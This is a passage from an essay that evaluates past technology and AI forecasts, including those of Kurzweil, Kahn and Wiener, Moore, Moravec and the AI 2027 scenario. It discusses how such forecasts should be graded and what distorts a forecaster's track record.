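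Kurzweil's predictions about software were better, as a commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out. Speech recognition and machine translation became good enough for ordinary conversation in the late 2010s, some years after he expected. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted this in 1999 by extrapolating from the performance of the methods then in use. Kurzweil also predicted that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, at a time when many researchers had given up on them. This is evidence in his favour because he based the prediction on hardware growth, before anyone knew which software would work.

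Predictions about society often failed for reasons unrelated to computing. The New Atlantis, citing a critical review in *Forbes*, singled out Kurzweil's prediction that advances in computing would have produced continued economic expansion by 2009. Instead, there was a deep recession that year. He also expected most meetings to be remote in 2019, which was wrong then but may have been right for part of 2020 because of the pandemic. A grader who checked a year later would have credited him with foreseeing a change that computing made possible but did not cause.

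Kurzweil's defenders often say that his predictions come true, but late. "Late" could mean at least two things. If everything arrives ten years later than he predicts, the singularity moves from 2045 to 2055. If everything takes twice as long, the forty years from 2005 become eighty, and the date moves to 2085. Someone could test these two versions by grading his predictions for 2019 again in 2029 and 2039. But many of those predictions will stay true once they come true, so almost any optimistic forecaster's score would rise with time.

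### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's most important open prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Judges in the test hold written conversations with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which. In 2002, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on the outcome. Kurzweil argues that if a machine passes in 2033 instead, Kapor will win the money, but Kurzweil's view of the future will still have been essentially correct.

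The forecast looks much less strange than it did in 1999. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations when it was instructed to play a particular character. The bet requires a harder test, in which expert judges interview each candidate for two hours, and it is still open in November 2026.

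Human-level ability in all intellectual work is a still higher standard. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes one forecaster's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that AI could fully take over coding at a leading AI company by January 2030, if development goes as fast as technically feasible. These forecasters expect unusually fast progress, and coding is only part of human-level ability. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is therefore possible but early even by their standards.

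If he turns out to be right, it won't be for the reasons he gave. Companies made up for the shortfall in computing per dollar by spending billions on each generation of models, and developers got much further by training neural networks on text than by reverse-engineering the brain.

### Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and on time.

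Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the figure at about 45 per cent. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. Among the worst were human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence.

When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, computers and communications stood out from the rest, which included transport, health, materials and defence. This is probably because electronics kept improving steadily while most other fields slowed down. Kay (1998) makes this point about Kahn's institute in *The future is not what it used to be*. Someone extrapolating from past progress in 1966 would have expected far too much change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of life, and too little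 only in electronics.

This supports extrapolation in computing, but it also shows the method's main weakness, which is that Kahn and Wiener didn't know which trends would last. In 1967 aircraft and medicines had impressive records too. The successful forecasts were also fairly vague. "Pervasive business use of computers" specifies no speed or price, so it could have come true even if computing had grown much more slowly.

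Kahn and Wiener were extremely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but points to their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They put the odds of these at up to five to one in favour, or 83 per cent, so they must have thought the first 100 even more likely.

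### Moore's chips and Moravec's robots

Moore's forecast of 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 is much easier to grade because it has a number, a unit and a date. The memory chip on his 1975 chart met the forecast by the higher of his two component counts and fell one doubling short by the lower, which made him only a year late on a ten-year forecast. He would score worse if only chips in ordinary production counted. His 1965 article also mentioned automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. Both arrived, but he gave no dates for them.

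Moravec's forecasts about robots show that predicting what machines will be able to do is harder than predicting how much computing power they will have. In a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he expected that by 2010 human-sized robots with the abilities of a lizard would be vacuuming, dusting and taking out the rubbish. By 2040 he expected robots as intelligent as people. An ordinary personal computer in 2010 had at least as much computing power as he thought the lizard-like robots would need. Robot vacuum cleaners have since become common, but in 2026 very few homes have a machine that also dusts and empties the bins.

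The hardware became available when predicted, so the error was in predicting what machines would be able to do with it. Moravec himself had written in 1988 that it is harder to give a machine perception and movement than skill at chess. A forecaster can know this and still be unable to estimate how many extra years perception and movement will take.

### AI 2027 against the first results

The AI 2027 scenario is unusual because its forecasters made many numerical predictions and published a grading of them within a year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

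| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the forecasters weighted the predictions. With equal weights, the average pace is 75 per cent and the median is 84 per cent. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and these were mostly on schedule. The forecasters gave computing power less weight because they are more uncertain about how much ability a given amount of it will produce.

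Cotra's forecast of transformative AI had a similar pattern. Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong, finds that Cotra came close on the price of computing and on companies' willingness to pay for it. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was too low because she relied mainly on a study of an image-recognition task that was already easy, and methods improve faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do.

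People grading a forecast can disagree even about a single number. The AI Futures Project calls progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, calls the scenario's prediction for that benchmark "remarkably close", because Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82 per cent at the end of September 2025. That score came from a setup that gave the model extra computing power to make several attempts, and AI-2027 didn't specify which kind of score would count.

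In August 2026 the project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent of the predicted pace. But it had also removed the old benchmark and computing predictions from the calculation, so the new estimate and the earlier one don't cover the same predictions. The project's biggest miss was public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey it had chosen. The forecasters suspect that the survey is a poor measure, but they still count the result as a miss. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026.

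Naam's comparison of the scenario with real research tasks at OpenAI, discussed above, is far less favourable. A company's revenue and its models' reliability on difficult work can evidently improve at very different rates, and averaging them into a single pace hides the difference.

The project uses the pace to adjust its dates. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, an event 21 months away takes 28 months, so full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027. At 60 per cent, it would arrive in early 2028. This is a sensible way to learn from errors, but it assumes that later steps will fall behind by the same proportion as earlier ones. In its first grading, the project expected progress to slow as growth in computing and the number of researchers slowed.

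Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, did better with an earlier attempt. In 2021 he described the next five years of AI in a blog post, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises as almost entirely right. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The flood of AI propaganda he expected did not materialise. Alexander, who wrote this praise, also helped write AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge. But two of the three errors he lists were about events that happened sooner than Kokotajlo predicted, unlike most of Kurzweil's errors.

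### What distorts a track record

A percentage of correct predictions means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100 per cent, but explains that Caplan mostly bets against other people's unlikely claims. Muehlhauser notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the items on Kahn and Wiener's list, so there is no baseline for comparison. Armstrong's readers raised the same problem about Kurzweil's predictions.

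One reader suggested a self-described psychic's 1998 book as a control group for predictions based on computing growth. The psychic predicted that the average computer in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory, but new computers that year typically had a gigabyte or more. Extending the trend in memory sizes would have given a much closer estimate, so knowing about computing growth can improve predictions.

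Another commenter pointed out that related predictions shouldn't count as separate successes. For example, 1,000 nearly identical predictions about computer speed would almost all be right or wrong together. Several of Kurzweil's predictions depend on the same growth in chips, so his list of 172 provides much less evidence than 172 independent predictions would.

According to Luu, forecasters with poor records pick out a few predictions that came true, or came close, and use them to sell the next set. Luu also accuses Kurzweil of rounding up his starting figures. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual annual rise at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for passing one year per year to 2029, about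 18 years later than he first predicted.

Such examples suggest that forecasters may choose dates they hope to live to see. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who had noticed the pattern in colleagues' predictions, and the journalist Joel Garreau. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, does not fit the pattern neatly, because he would be 97 in 2045, well beyond a normal lifespan, but he expects medicine to keep him alive.

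In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found no clear sign that the dates clustered near the end of the forecasters' expected lives. Over a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of when that was. A 45-year-old forecaster who says "in twenty years" will usually name a date within their own lifetime, so the law could seem true even if nobody is thinking about their own death.
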